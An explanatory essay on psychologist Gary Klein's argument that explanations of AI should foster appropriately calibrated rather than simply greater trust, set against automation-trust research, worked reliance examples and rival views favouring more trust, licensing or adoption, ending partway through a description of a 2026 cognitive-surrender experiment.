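# Gary Klein on appropriate trust in AI

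## Trust, reliance and the research on automation before AI

Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is trust that matches what a system can do on a given task in a given situation. A radiologist with appropriate trust in a scan-reading program would rely on it for the kinds of scan it classifies well and check its results closely on the rest. Many researchers call this calibrated trust. The American psychologist Gary Klein, writing mostly with the psychologists Robert Hoffman and Shane Mueller, has argued that explanations of AI should help people trust it appropriately rather than simply trust it more.

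Klein is known for his work on naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people decide in real working conditions. He studied firefighters and other experts at work and found that laboratory models described decisions under time pressure poorly. He came to AI through Explainable AI (XAI), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA on methods for making AI systems understandable to people. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), written for that programme, surveys what several disciplines know about good explanations. Klein, of the firm MacroCognition, was one of its five authors. The拾 paper also lists rules for machines as "team players", which come partly from a 2005 paper by Klein and three others. For instance, a machine should be predictable and should signal its status and intentions to its teammates.

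### Trust and reliance

Long before the DARPA programme, engineers and psychologists had studied how people trust autopilots, plant controllers and other automation, and the AI literature still uses their vocabulary. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a system or another person will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice or leaving a task to it. According to *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020), nearly every later study of trust in automation has followed Lee and See's definition of trust.

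The distinction between trust and reliance comes from the psychology of attitudes, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on a system without trusting it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Mary, who doubts the accuracy of her new GPS but uses it on an unfamiliar route because some guidance is better than none. Someone who only counted how often she followed its directions would conclude that she trusted it. In another version, Mary recognises a landmark halfway and turns the GPS off, still thinking it is poor, although it works well.

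When a system gives advice, the advice is right or wrong and the person follows it or does not, which makes four outcomes:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The person rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

When Mary switches off a GPS that works, she is under-relying on it. Lee and See cite a similar case in which paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Their example of over-reliance is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Leaving a task to a system in conditions it cannot handle is also over-reliance, even if nothing goes wrong.

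The table sorts decisions after the fact. When Mary decides, she does not know which column she is in. She can only go by what she believes about the device and the kind of road she is on, so her decision depends partly on how much she trusts the device.

### Muir and the pasteurisation plant

By the early 1980s computers were giving advice in many fields, and researchers soon found people following it even when it was clearly wrong. In 1987 Bonnie Muir published a model of trust between people and machines, aimed at calibrating users' trust in decision aids. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, credit Muir with the idea of calibrated trust, a state in which a user's trust corresponds exactly to the system's capabilities and actual performance. By that definition, too much trust is a calibration error, as is too little.

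Muir developed the model in 1994 from research on trust between people. The sociologist Bernard Barber had treated trust as the expectations that the natural and moral order will persist, that others will perform their roles competently, and that they will honour a duty to put someone else's interests first. Work on close relationships described how partners first find each other's acts predictable, then see each other as dependable, and finally have faith in how the other will behave in new situations. Muir expected trust in an unfamiliar machine to grow in the same order.

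Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996) reports two experiments that tested the model. Participants ran a simulated milk pasteurising plant, in which milk flowed from a vat through a heater. Milk that left the heater between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counted as product, hotter milk burned and went to waste, and cooler milk recirculated. Participants controlled the heating by hand but could run the feed pump either manually or with an automatic controller.

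Jieun Lee, who later rebuilt the plant in software, describes the design of the main experiment. The experimenters altered both the pump's response to commands and the display of its rate. Each could independently be accurate, wrong by a constant amount, or wrong by an amount that varied at random, which gave nine versions of the plant. The operators rated their trust after each run.

Faults in the pump's response and in its display both lowered trust. Over repeated runs, trust tended to grow when the pump was accurate or its error was constant, but not when the error varied. An operator can learn to allow for a constant error, such as a pump that always delivers ten per cent too much, but not for a random one.

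In both experiments, Muir and Moray found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced that trust, even if it didn't harm the plant's overall performance. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and took over by hand when they didn't. They also monitored it less the more they trusted it. This makes excessive trust hard to correct, because the people who trust too much are the least likely to see a failure. The *Royal Majesty* crew, for example, had a whole day to notice the failure and did not.

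Faith was the best predictor of trust early on, then dependability, and finally predictability. This was the reverse of the predicted order, as if newcomers began with an assumption about the machine and only later attended to what it did. When Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with twelve male students in Japan, dropping three who let the plant crash, dependability was the best predictor at every stage. Lee suggests that people's familiarity with automation has changed since the 1980s. But the sample was small and the rebuilt plant may have run at different default flow rates, so the order remains unsettled.

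The link between trust and use is better supported, but weaker than the original result suggests. In Jieun Lee's replication, the correlation between trust in the pump and time spent in automatic mode was 0.31, so differences in trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation in use. Three of the nine operators ran the pump by hand throughout and another three left it on automatic throughout, whatever happened to their trust. Operators' confidence in their own manual skill explains part of the remaining variation. In experiments on a similar simulated plant, reported in John Lee's thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, operators' choice between manual and automatic control followed their trust combined with this confidence. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), from the US Air Force Research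 Laboratory, likewise treats trust as only one of the things that lead a person to use an AI system, and separates attitudes from behaviour.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its terms for problems in how people use automation. They defined use as voluntarily turning automation on or off, misuse as relying on it too much, and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. Misuse can lead people to monitor automation poorly or can bias their decisions. Disuse, they found, is commonly caused by false alarms.

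They explain disuse by base rates, meaning how often the problem an alarm is meant to detect actually occurs. Suppose an alarm catches every real fault and goes off wrongly in one check out of a hundred. If a real fault occurs once in a thousand checks, about ten of every eleven alarms are false. Operators who learn to ignore such an alarm are right that most of its warnings are false, but they will miss the real fault when it comes. Fixing this is up to whoever sets the alarm's threshold.

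Parasuraman and Riley use their last term, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator is left with whatever the machine doesn't do. They add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Because the problem is how the work was divided between operator and machine, calibrating the operator's trust will not fix it.

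### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See linked misuse and disuse to trust and defined appropriate trust more precisely, distinguishing three properties.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches its capabilities. Too much trust, called overtrust, tends to lead to misuse of the system, and too little, called distrust, tends to lead to disuse.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose Mary's GPS is right 95 per cent of the time on main roads and 50 per cent on forest tracks, but her confidence in it drops only from 75 to 70 per cent when she leaves the main road. Her trust changes little despite the large drop in capability, so its resolution is poor. Her trust may still be close to the GPS's average accuracy, so anyone who measured only the average would think it was well calibrated.

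Specificity is the degree to which trust depends on the particular part of a system or the particular moment. With high functional specificity, Mary trusts the route her navigation system suggests but not its estimated arrival time. With high temporal specificity, her trust falls when she enters a tunnel and the signal weakens, then recovers when she comes out. Functional specificity was limited in the earlier pasteuriser experiments, where distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of that component, but not to an independent component of the same plant.

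A trusting disposition apparently doesn't stop people from noticing when automation fails. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability was constant, against 18.7 per cent for the others. They suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that highly trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do.

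They say trust should rest on performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). People reason from one to another, for example by guessing from how a controller works that it will cope badly with a sudden surge. An explanation of an AI system is largely information about process, so the question of whether explanations help people trust appropriately was already part of this framework.

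The goal of appropriate trust is about three decades older than Klein's work in the DARPA programme. His group adds an argument about the kind of explanation that serves this goal. Earlier researchers had already tried explaining systems to their users. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2003 that telling people why an aid might err raised their trust in it even when the aid did not deserve it.

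### Rival definitions

Researchers agree on the goal but not on what it means. Mehrotra and colleagues searched for studies published from 2012 to mid-2022, found 1,697 articles and kept 65. The most common term in these was "calibrated trust" (16 papers), followed by "appropriate reliance" (8) and "warranted trust" (6). The review's table lists 21 definitions, including a few older ones, under eight different names. Ten of the 21 are for "appropriate trust".

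Some definitions of appropriate trust differ only in wording, but others differ in who they count as trusting appropriately. One group compares a person's belief about how trustworthy a system is with how trustworthy it actually is. Mehrotra and colleagues take this approach, calling trust appropriate exactly when the two are equal. Another group counts decisions, for instance as the share of tasks on which people used the system's prediction when it was right or did not use it when it was wrong. A participant who accepts everything from a system that is right nine times in ten scores 90 per cent on that measure, even though they have not distinguished good outputs from bad ones and their trust therefore has no resolution in Lee and See's sense.

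Warranted trust, on one definition, must also be caused by the system's trustworthiness, so that changing the system's capability would change the trust. A shopper who trusts a reliable website because it looks polished has the right amount of trust for the wrong reason, and would trust a fraudulent site with the same design. "Justified trust" has two meanings within the review. In one paper it means that users can reliably predict the model's output, which is a test of understanding. Mehrotra and colleagues use it for behaviour that suits the system's trustworthiness, which Lee and See would call appropriate reliance.

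The measures differ in the same way. Nearly 40 per cent of the papers measured trust as a belief, usually with questionnaires, about 26 per cent measured behaviour, and nearly 20 per cent measured both. The rest had no user study that measured appropriate trust. Researchers can therefore report success at fostering appropriate trust in two experiments that measured different things. When Mary follows a sound GPS that she doubts, for example, a questionnaire would show that her trust is poorly calibrated, while a count of her turns would show perfect reliance.

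## Klein's argument for appropriate trust

The argument that Klein shares with Hoffman and Mueller appears in most detail in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), a paper on how to measure whether a system's explanations of itself have helped its users. Klein was the third of four authors. According to a note in the journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), Hoffman contributed the material on trust and performance, so the wording on those subjects is probably his, though Klein approved the paper.

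### From explanation to reliance

The 2018 paper sets out a model of how explanation is supposed to work. A new user gets some instruction and forms a first mental model of the system, an understanding of how it works, what it does well and how it fails. The user refines this mental model through experience, including the system's explanations. A good mental model leads to appropriate trust, which supports appropriate reliance and better performance. Suppose a radiologist learns that a scan-reading program depends heavily on fine texture. She might infer that it will do badly on blurred scans, trust it less on those, and read them herself.

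Hoffman and colleagues introduce these links with the words "by hypothesis". They use the model mainly to work out what researchers should measure at each step.

They propose two measures of the explanation itself. Independent researchers judge its "goodness" with a checklist before any user has worked with it. Users then rate their satisfaction, meaning how well they feel they understand the system. To test the satisfaction scale, the team gave eight volunteers good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30, a large difference but only marginally significant with so few people. Since the bad explanations were sparse and partly wrong, the test shows at most that people give lower ratings to plainly poor explanations, not that satisfied users understand more. The 2023 version warns that people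 may feel satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

Researchers can examine users' mental models by asking them to predict what the AI will do on new cases or to draw a diagram of how it works. They can also use a short form of ShadowBox, a training method associated with Klein, in which users list what is right and wrong with an explanation and compare their list with an expert's. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method because different methods can give different results. They cite a study in which users who drew adequate diagrams predicted no better, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. Good performance is therefore poor evidence of a good mental model, although the simplest reading of the chain would let researchers infer one from the other.

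The step from trust to reliance has less support. The authors write that appropriate reliance "presumably" hinges on appropriate trust. The weak correlation in Jieun Lee's pasteurising plant suggests that other factors can easily break this link. Hoffman and colleagues also expect reliance to be appropriate when users have explored the system's competence envelope, the range of conditions within which it performs well. In the 2023 version, exploring means experiencing how, when and why the AI fails.

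By 2023 the authors were calling the model "deficient" as an account of psychology, though they kept it as a guide to measurement. People rarely understand a complex system after one explanation. They notice a gap in their understanding, tell themselves a story about how the system works, and judge whether it is plausible, rather than passing through fixed stages.

### Justified and unjustified trust

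Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a paper with Klein as fourth of seven authors, state the aim most directly. Explanation should raise trust only where more trust is justified. They credit Hoffman, in a 2017 taxonomy, with distinguishing justified from unjustified trust and justified from unjustified mistrust. Mary, the driver with the GPS, could be in all four states during one journey:

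| | The GPS does this well | The GPS does this badly |
|---|---|---|
| Mary trusts it | Justified trust: routes on main roads | Unjustified trust: arrival times in snow |
| Mary mistrusts it | Unjustified mistrust: detours around traffic jams | Justified mistrust: routes on forest tracks |

Hoffman and colleagues think such mixtures are the norm in complex workplaces. An overall rating of the GPS would hide Mary's errors about the detours and the arrival times, and an explanation that corrected both might not change the rating.

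Mueller and colleagues consider both justified trust and justified mistrust good results of an explanation, because both help a user decide which functions to hand to the machine. A developer who measures success only by rising trust would count it as a failure when Mary learned to ignore the GPS on forest tracks.

### Trusting as exploration

Hoffman and colleagues wrote in 2018 that trusting an explainable system "will always be exploratory". Users should keep testing where the system works instead of settling on one level of trust. They need to check the reasons for believing an output and learn when not to follow a recommendation that looks sound. They also need to anticipate conditions in which they should not trust the system even though it is working properly. For instance, a program designed for adult chest scans might process a child's scan without any fault and give the radiologist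 a poor reading with no warning, because children lie outside its competence envelope.

The paper describes one path a user might take with a neural network that classifies images. A sceptical user receives a good explanation and comes to trust the system with good reason. Then the system makes a mistake that no human would make, and the user swings to unjustified mistrust, doubting every classification. After further explanations and more experience with the system, the user arrives at appropriate trust and reliance. This example is an illustration, not an experimental result, but Mueller and colleagues also make the general point that reliance can collapse when an AI fails in a way a human never would.

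A bizarre error justifies some extra caution on images that look easy. It is evidence that the network does not recognise objects as people do, so the user's sense of which images are hard is a poor guide to where the network will fail. But the user goes wrong by doubting the network on every image, including kinds on which it has a long record of success. To correct this, an explanation has to show which images share the feature that caused the error. General reassurance about the network's accuracy would not help the user tell those images from the rest.

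Because trust shifts in this way, *Measures for explainable AI* objects to the metaphor of calibration, which it traces to Lee and See. It argues that the metaphor treats trust as a single state developing towards one stable, ideal value. The objection applies to the everyday sense of "calibration" more than to Lee and See's use of it, because their idea of specificity already allowed for such changes. The two groups agree on most of the substance, but Hoffman and his co-authors put more weight on how trust changes with experience.

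That emphasis affects how researchers should run experiments. Researchers usually give trust questionnaires only once, after participants have finished their tasks. From a final rating of four out of five, they cannot tell whether trust stayed steady or collapsed after a strange error and then recovered. Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking selected questions after individual cases or explanations, and giving the full questionnaire midway and again at the end. The 2023 version reports that later studies suggest people need fewer than ten cases to form a reasonable mental model and begin to trust a system. In a session of a hundred cases, a single measurement at the end would miss that period. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that frequent questions burden participants, so researchers have to choose when to ask them.

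Giving a questionnaire repeatedly is not enough to make it a measure of appropriate trust. On the trust scale in the 2023 paper, users rate their agreement that they can count on the tool "to be correct all the time". Strong agreement raises the score, even though it is a sign of overtrust in any system that makes errors. A draft item in the 2018 paper, on whether an explanation let users judge when to trust the tool and when not to, came closer to the authors' aim. The seven-item satisfaction scale printed in 2023 does not include it. Researchers who use these scales must still compare each rating with how well the system does on that kind of case.

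### Why more trust is the wrong target

An explanation can persuade people without informing them. Mueller and colleagues connect this danger with the illusion of explanatory depth, Rozenblit and Keil's 2002 term for people's overconfidence in their understanding of complex systems. Most people feel they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. Extra material about an AI system can create the same false sense of understanding, so that users find the system more trustworthy without understanding it better or performing better with it. The features that make an explanation clear and convincing can also lead users to trust a system that does not deserve it.

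Mueller and colleagues also cite a 2020 thesis by Lamia Alam, one of the paper's co-authors, on a simulated diagnosis system. Explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis, which suggests that people use explanations when something surprises them. Explanations of single decisions improved satisfaction at the time, while explanations of how the whole system worked affected final judgments of understanding. But the illusion of explanatory depth would inflate ratings of satisfaction and understanding, so these ratings cannot show whether users learned where the system fails.

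A known remedy for the illusion is to make people put their understanding into words. This is one reason the group favours self-explanation, in which users work out for themselves how a system behaves from the material they receive. In 2019, Klein, Hoffman and Mueller drew up a scorecard that ranks the support an AI system gives for self-explanation. The lowest level is no explanation. The next levels, in ascending order, are highlighted features (such as a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced a decision), examples of success, descriptions of the mechanism, and the system's reasoning. Examples of failure rank higher still, followed by comparisons and, at the top, diagnoses of why the system failed.

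The authors suppose that higher levels generally give users more relevant information, though they do not claim that a higher level always works better. They suggest that diagnosing failures may be the most powerful kind of explanation because it shows what separates success from failure. *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Quotient*, an undated page from ShadowBox, the training company where Klein is chief scientist, says that developers have not got that far. It gives no example for the top level and says that the company has no real-world ones.

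### A worked example with 100 cases

A user who knows where an AI system fails can get more cases right than either would alone. Suppose each judges the same 100 cases, of which 60 are routine and 40 unusual. The AI is right on 57 of the routine cases and 23 of the unusual ones, for a total of 80. The user is right on 42 and 28, for a total of 70. If the user accepts the AI's judgment on the routine cases and relies on their own on the unusual ones, they get 85 right.

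| Whose answer the user takes | Cases decided by the AI | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the user's own | 0 | 70 |
| The AI's in 60 cases picked at random | 60 | 76 on average |
| Always the AI's | 100 | 80 |
| The AI's in the 60 routine cases only | 60 | 85 |

If the user relies on the AI for 60 cases picked at random, they get 60 per cent of the AI's 80 correct answers and 40 per cent of their own 70, which is 48 plus 28, or 76. If they rely on it only for the routine cases, they get the AI's 57 correct answers plus 28 of their own, or 85. The user relies on the AI equally often in both scenarios, so the nine extra correct answers come entirely from knowing that the AI is less reliable on unusual cases.

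Raising trust across the board would help the user who picks at random. Accepting more of the AI's answers would raise their score from 76 towards 80, but never past it. It could also lower their score if the mix of cases changed. With 20 routine and 80 unusual cases and the same success rates, a user who accepted everything would score 65, compared with 70 for the user working alone and 75 for a user who knew the blind spot.

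Even this user gets 15 cases wrong. They accept the AI's wrong answer on three routine cases and make 12 mistakes on the unusual ones, where the AI may sometimes have been right. Their trust is appropriate for each kind of case, but they can't use it to identify individual errors. The example also assumes that the user can recognise an unusual case on sight, which may be the hardest part in real work.

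### Collaborator or tool

Three years before the measurement paper, Klein had asked for a much richer kind of trust in *Domination Versus Domestication*, a short essay for the website Edge (Klein, 2015). He hoped that AI might grow from a tool into a collaborator, as people had turned wolves into dogs. The essay's example is a GPS that tells a driver to turn left where left seems wrong. If the driver asked "Left?", a friend reading a map would hear the doubt and respond to it. The GPS could not explain its intentions in terms the driver would understand, or reflect on whether its assumptions were plausible. Today's chatbots can answer "Are you sure?" in ordinary language, so Klein's complaint no longer holds literally, but a fluent reply may still be a poor guide to whether the route is right.

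Klein considered "trust in automation" too narrow an idea for such a partnership, because it covered only whether operators could believe a system's outputs and whether they suspected bugs or hacking. People trust colleagues for further reasons. They believe a colleague is benevolent, wants them to succeed, and has the integrity to admit mistakes and accept blame. They understand how the colleague thinks, which gives them common ground for clearing up ambiguities. They also share values, which Klein took to mean making similar trade-offs when values conflict.

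The company's later language is different. ShadowBox's *AIQ* (2021) described a team led by Klein that was building tools to help people and AI systems "better collaborate". The undated page for the resulting toolkit says of AI systems, "They are not our teammates, they are tools." The page's stated aims include helping users place "appropriate trust" in these systems and raising adoption.

The essay and the company's statement agree about existing AI but differ about what AI should be. Klein already called the GPS a tool in 2015, and thought that turning AI into a collaborator would be extremely difficult. Still, he hopes in the essay that AI will become more than a tool, while ShadowBox holds that AI is meant to serve. This difference also changes what trust has to cover, because a tool has no goodwill or integrity for the user to judge. Accuracy and reliability, two of the essay's grounds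 for trust, still apply to a tool. So does the user's understanding of how it works, which is close to what the later papers call a mental model.

An unsigned company page is weak evidence that Klein personally changed his mind. The joint papers are better evidence of a shift, because they discuss trust in terms of tasks, competence and errors. In 2018, Hoffman and colleagues dismissed one questionnaire as inapplicable to explainable AI. It asked whether a robot was nice and seemed to have real feelings.

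Klein wrote in the essay that an AI collaborator would have to judge which actions would make it "appear trustworthy" to its human partner, which is hard to reconcile with the later argument. A system good at this could win trust it didn't deserve, which is the danger that Mueller and colleagues describe in persuasive explanations. Klein probably did not mean appearance alone, since the essay ends by imagining AI systems that actually become trustworthy. But the essay gives the human partner no way to tell such systems from ones that have only learned to look trustworthy. The later work tries to provide a way by having users study where the system fails.

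### Klein's recent comments on AI

Klein's more recent public comments on AI are mostly about human expertise. In a Psychology Today post, *The Difference Between Expertise and Experts* (2025), he describes a "war" on expertise, fought most vigorously by advocates of information technology. They say generative AI is sufficient for complex tasks and often more competent than skilled people. Klein disagrees because he thinks they overlook key strengths of people, especially skilled ones.

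In another piece, which Garfield summarises in *Lucidea's Lens*, Klein advises readers on how to judge demonstrations that AI outperforms experts. His example is a machine-learning model for cardiac problems in the emergency department. The model learned from data on outcomes, whereas emergency physicians often don't learn what happened to their patients. Its data came from health records that Klein suspected already contained many of the staff's expert judgments. Although the model grew to 16,405 variables, its performance levelled off at about 20, few enough to teach to physicians. Klein still thought such projects useful for augmenting expertise. These points matter for appropriate trust because a physician deciding whether to follow the model needs to know how it compares with their own judgment, and an unfair comparison would lead them to defer too often.

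In March 2026 Klein discussed AI on *How to Decide* (2026), an episode of the podcast Bounce! Conversations with Larry Weeks. The host's outline lists the outsourcing of decisions to AI, the erosion of expertise, and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people cannot easily put into words. In the outline and the 2025 post, the emphasis has moved from what users know about the machine to what they can still do without it, but neither suggests that Klein has given up the argument for appropriate trust.

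The 100 cases show how the two concerns are connected. The best strategy scored 85 because the user could judge 28 of the 40 unusual cases correctly. If years of leaving decisions to the AI reduced that number to 20, the same strategy would score 77, and the user would do better to accept everything the AI proposed, despite its blind spot.

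## The case for more trust, and other alternatives to Klein's view

A user might do better to accept everything an AI proposes because people have lost skill or because the AI has improved. If AI systems now outperform most of their users, the errors that worry Klein, Hoffman and Mueller may do less harm than people do by ignoring good advice.

### Too little trust as the main obstacle

In 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, said that "our operators must come to trust the outputs of AI systems". The same statement called a responsible AI ecosystem the foundation for that trust, so she wasn't asking for blind trust. In *Developing AI Trust*, a paper for people who test military systems, Razin and Alexander (2024) quote Hicks and trace the same aim through later policy, including the department's 2022 strategy for responsible AI, which made trust among warfighters, leaders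 and the public its desired end state. Trust matters because operators get no benefit from a system they refuse to use, however well it works.

Psychologists had already seen such refusals in the laboratory. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. But Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement on structured tasks.

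Recent results in medicine suggest that such aversion could now do harm. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, an AI system for diagnosis, in *Science* and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The system works step by step (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). It simulates a panel of clinical experts to decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and it revises its hypotheses as results come in.

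In the hardest test, MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians scored 47 per cent. The gap was smaller in a separate study of emergency diagnosis, reported in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), where an OpenAI model was right or close in 67 per cent of cases and physicians in 55 per cent.

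The complex cases matter most for Klein's argument. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the wise user accepted the AI's answers on routine cases and personally decided the unusual ones. Microsoft's result suggests that unusual cases may be where a physician working alone needs the AI most.

Suppose the AI in the example improves on the 40 unusual cases, while the user still gets 28 of them right. The AI still gets 57 of the 60 routine cases right.

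| Unusual cases the AI gets right | Score if the user accepts everything | Score if the user keeps the unusual cases |
|---|---|---|
| 23 (the original example) | 80 | 85 |
| 28 | 85 | 85 |
| 33 | 90 | 85 |
| 38 | 95 | 85 |

Once the AI gets more than 28 of the 40 unusual cases right, a user who was previously wise to keep those cases loses points by doing so. If the AI gets 38 right, the user loses ten points. Users also need to know less about where the AI fails when its average is as high as 95, because even if all five of its errors fell among the unusual cases, it would still get 35 of them right.

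High trust is appropriate here because the AI is now right on 95 per cent of both kinds of case. The selective user goes wrong by acting on an outdated belief about the unusual cases, an error Hoffman calls unjustified mistrust. To refute the view that trust should match competence, someone would have to show that people do better when they trust a system more than its performance warrants.

The argument from a high average also depends on the test cases resembling the user's own. If only five of the 100 test cases were unusual, an AI could fail all of them and still score 95. A user who mostly handled unusual cases would then have no reason to accept its answers.

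Klein responds to claims that AI outperforms experts by questioning the comparison and emphasizing the strengths of skilled people, as he did in 2025. One could question the Microsoft study in the same way, since its physicians worked individually, without specialist teams, on simulated cases, and it did not measure patients' outcomes. These are good reasons not to assume the same results in a hospital, but they do not explain away a gap of 47 percentage points on the hardest cases. A physician who routinely overrode such a system on similar cases would need strong evidence for doing so.

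### Trust in motives and institutions

Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, accept that trust should match trustworthiness and reject the assumption that more trust is better. They disagree with the view that trust is only about competence. People also judge whether a system seems ethical and sincere, and the weight they give to this depends on the system. In one preprint covering 20 AI systems, perceived performance was the better indicator of trust in Google Maps, while perceived morality was the better indicator for autonomous killer drones.

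An account of trust based only on competence has trouble with cases like autonomous weapons. These weapons could hit their targets more efficiently than soldiers do, yet people distrust them largely because they consider them less moral. More accurate information about the weapons' aim would not address that objection.

Users' motives also matter. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people are less likely to see an AI as unjust when its unfair decision benefits them. In another experiment, people cheated more in a die-rolling task when they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm. Such users might know exactly how a system fails and rely on it for that reason, so a better mental model would not correct their reliance.

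Klein's 2015 essay also counted motives as grounds for trust, but he has since moved away from this view. He could reply that motives often matter because they affect what a system does well. Suppose a company pays for Mary's GPS to route drivers past its petrol stations. The device may be very good at that and still give her slow routes. Mary needs to know who paid for it, but she can treat this as information about where its advice will be poor.

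That reply doesn't cover responsibility or whether people should use the system at all. In a simulated drone-strike task, participants felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI assisted them. Everett and colleagues also imagine an AI that can teach and mark students' work as well as human teachers. Even if everyone involved trusted it to the right degree, a school could still have good reasons to keep its teachers, because appropriate trust helps people use a system well but doesn't settle which jobs a society should give to machines.

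### Testing and licensing instead of users' judgement

Airline passengers rely on manufacturers, regulators and trained crews to have studied where an autopilot fails, rather than studying it themselves. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a similar arrangement in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). A federal agency would review certain algorithms before they reach the market, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs.

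One argument for this approach is that a testing body can find failures too rare for individual users to notice a pattern. Suppose a scan-reading program fails on one kind of scan that turns up once in a thousand cases. A radiologist who reads ten scans a day with it would see that kind about once every 100 working days, too rarely to learn the pattern. A testing body that ran 100,000 scans would see about 100 examples and could then require a fix that protects every user. If the program failed on children, for instance, it could check the patient's date of birth and refuse the scan, so nobody would have to remember the limit.

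Razin and Alexander defend a more moderate version. They think operators need to understand what a system is designed to do and when to expect it to work, but have less need to know exactly how it works. They want testers to measure both the system's trustworthiness and people's trust in it. They think this should be done repeatedly and with the people concerned, because a system's trustworthiness depends on its setting and the goals of whoever relies on it.

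Their main example is the US Army's Patriot missile-defence system. In the 1991 Gulf War, 28 American soldiers died in a barracks in Saudi Arabia when the system failed to engage an incoming missile. The Army and its contractor still praised the system's successes. Testing before the 2003 invasion of Iraq included a few interceptions of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. During the war, friendly aircraft made tens of thousands of flights, many with features the tests had not covered.

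In 2003 Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three allied aircrew. The operators had the time and the means to examine the tracks and stop both engagements, but their training had taught them to trust the system rather than question unusual reports.

Both sides can use this case. Broader testing might have found the fault before the war, which supports stronger testing and licensing. Klein could reply that no test programme covers every condition, and that in the conditions it misses, the operator may be the last person able to notice a problem. If so, a licence should state the system's competence envelope, and operators should learn to recognise its limits.

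The approaches are compatible, and how best to divide the work between software and users depends on the limit in question. Software can enforce a limit based on a date of birth, but the user's judgement still matters because software cannot enforce limits that its designers don't know about. Licensing therefore reduces what users have to know about a system, but they still need appropriate trust.

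### Adoption as a goal in Klein's own camp

Klein's colleagues and his company, ShadowBox, also want people to use more AI. The first of four goals ShadowBox lists on its AIQ toolkit page is to increase the rate at which people adopt AI systems. ShadowBox says there that people use AI much less than expected because they don't understand it and sometimes fear it, and asks why anyone should spend heavily on a tool that users will reject. Hoffman, Klein and colleagues suggested in 2018 that ease of adoption could be a powerful test of an explainable system.

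Adoption and appropriate trust can go together. If people avoid a good system out of groundless fear, helping them understand it should increase both. ShadowBox's toolkit also gives limitations as much space as capabilities. Its Mental Model Matrix covers how the system works, how to make it work, how it fails, and how the user gets confused.

But adoption is a flawed measure of success for the same reason rising trust is. An honest account of a poor system should lower adoption, and the random and selective users in the earlier example adopted the AI to the same extent.

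Razin and Alexander observe that vendors and contractors generally have an interest in maximising trust. ShadowBox offers its services to organisations that want their AI systems used, so its customers may share that interest. This would conflict less with the goal of appropriate trust if ShadowBox also counted a justified decision not to use a system as a success.

### Which error is more common now

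Whether the adoption view gives the right advice today depends partly on whether people more often rely on AI too much or too little. The best-known recent evidence of over-reliance comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a working paper by Wharton School researchers Shaw and Nave (2026). They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own reasoning.

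The analysis covered 9,593 answers from 1,372 participants in three main experiments and a small additional online sample. Each participant attempted seven reasoning puzzles in which a tempting answer is wrong and the right one takes some thought. Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, always with a short, confident explanation.

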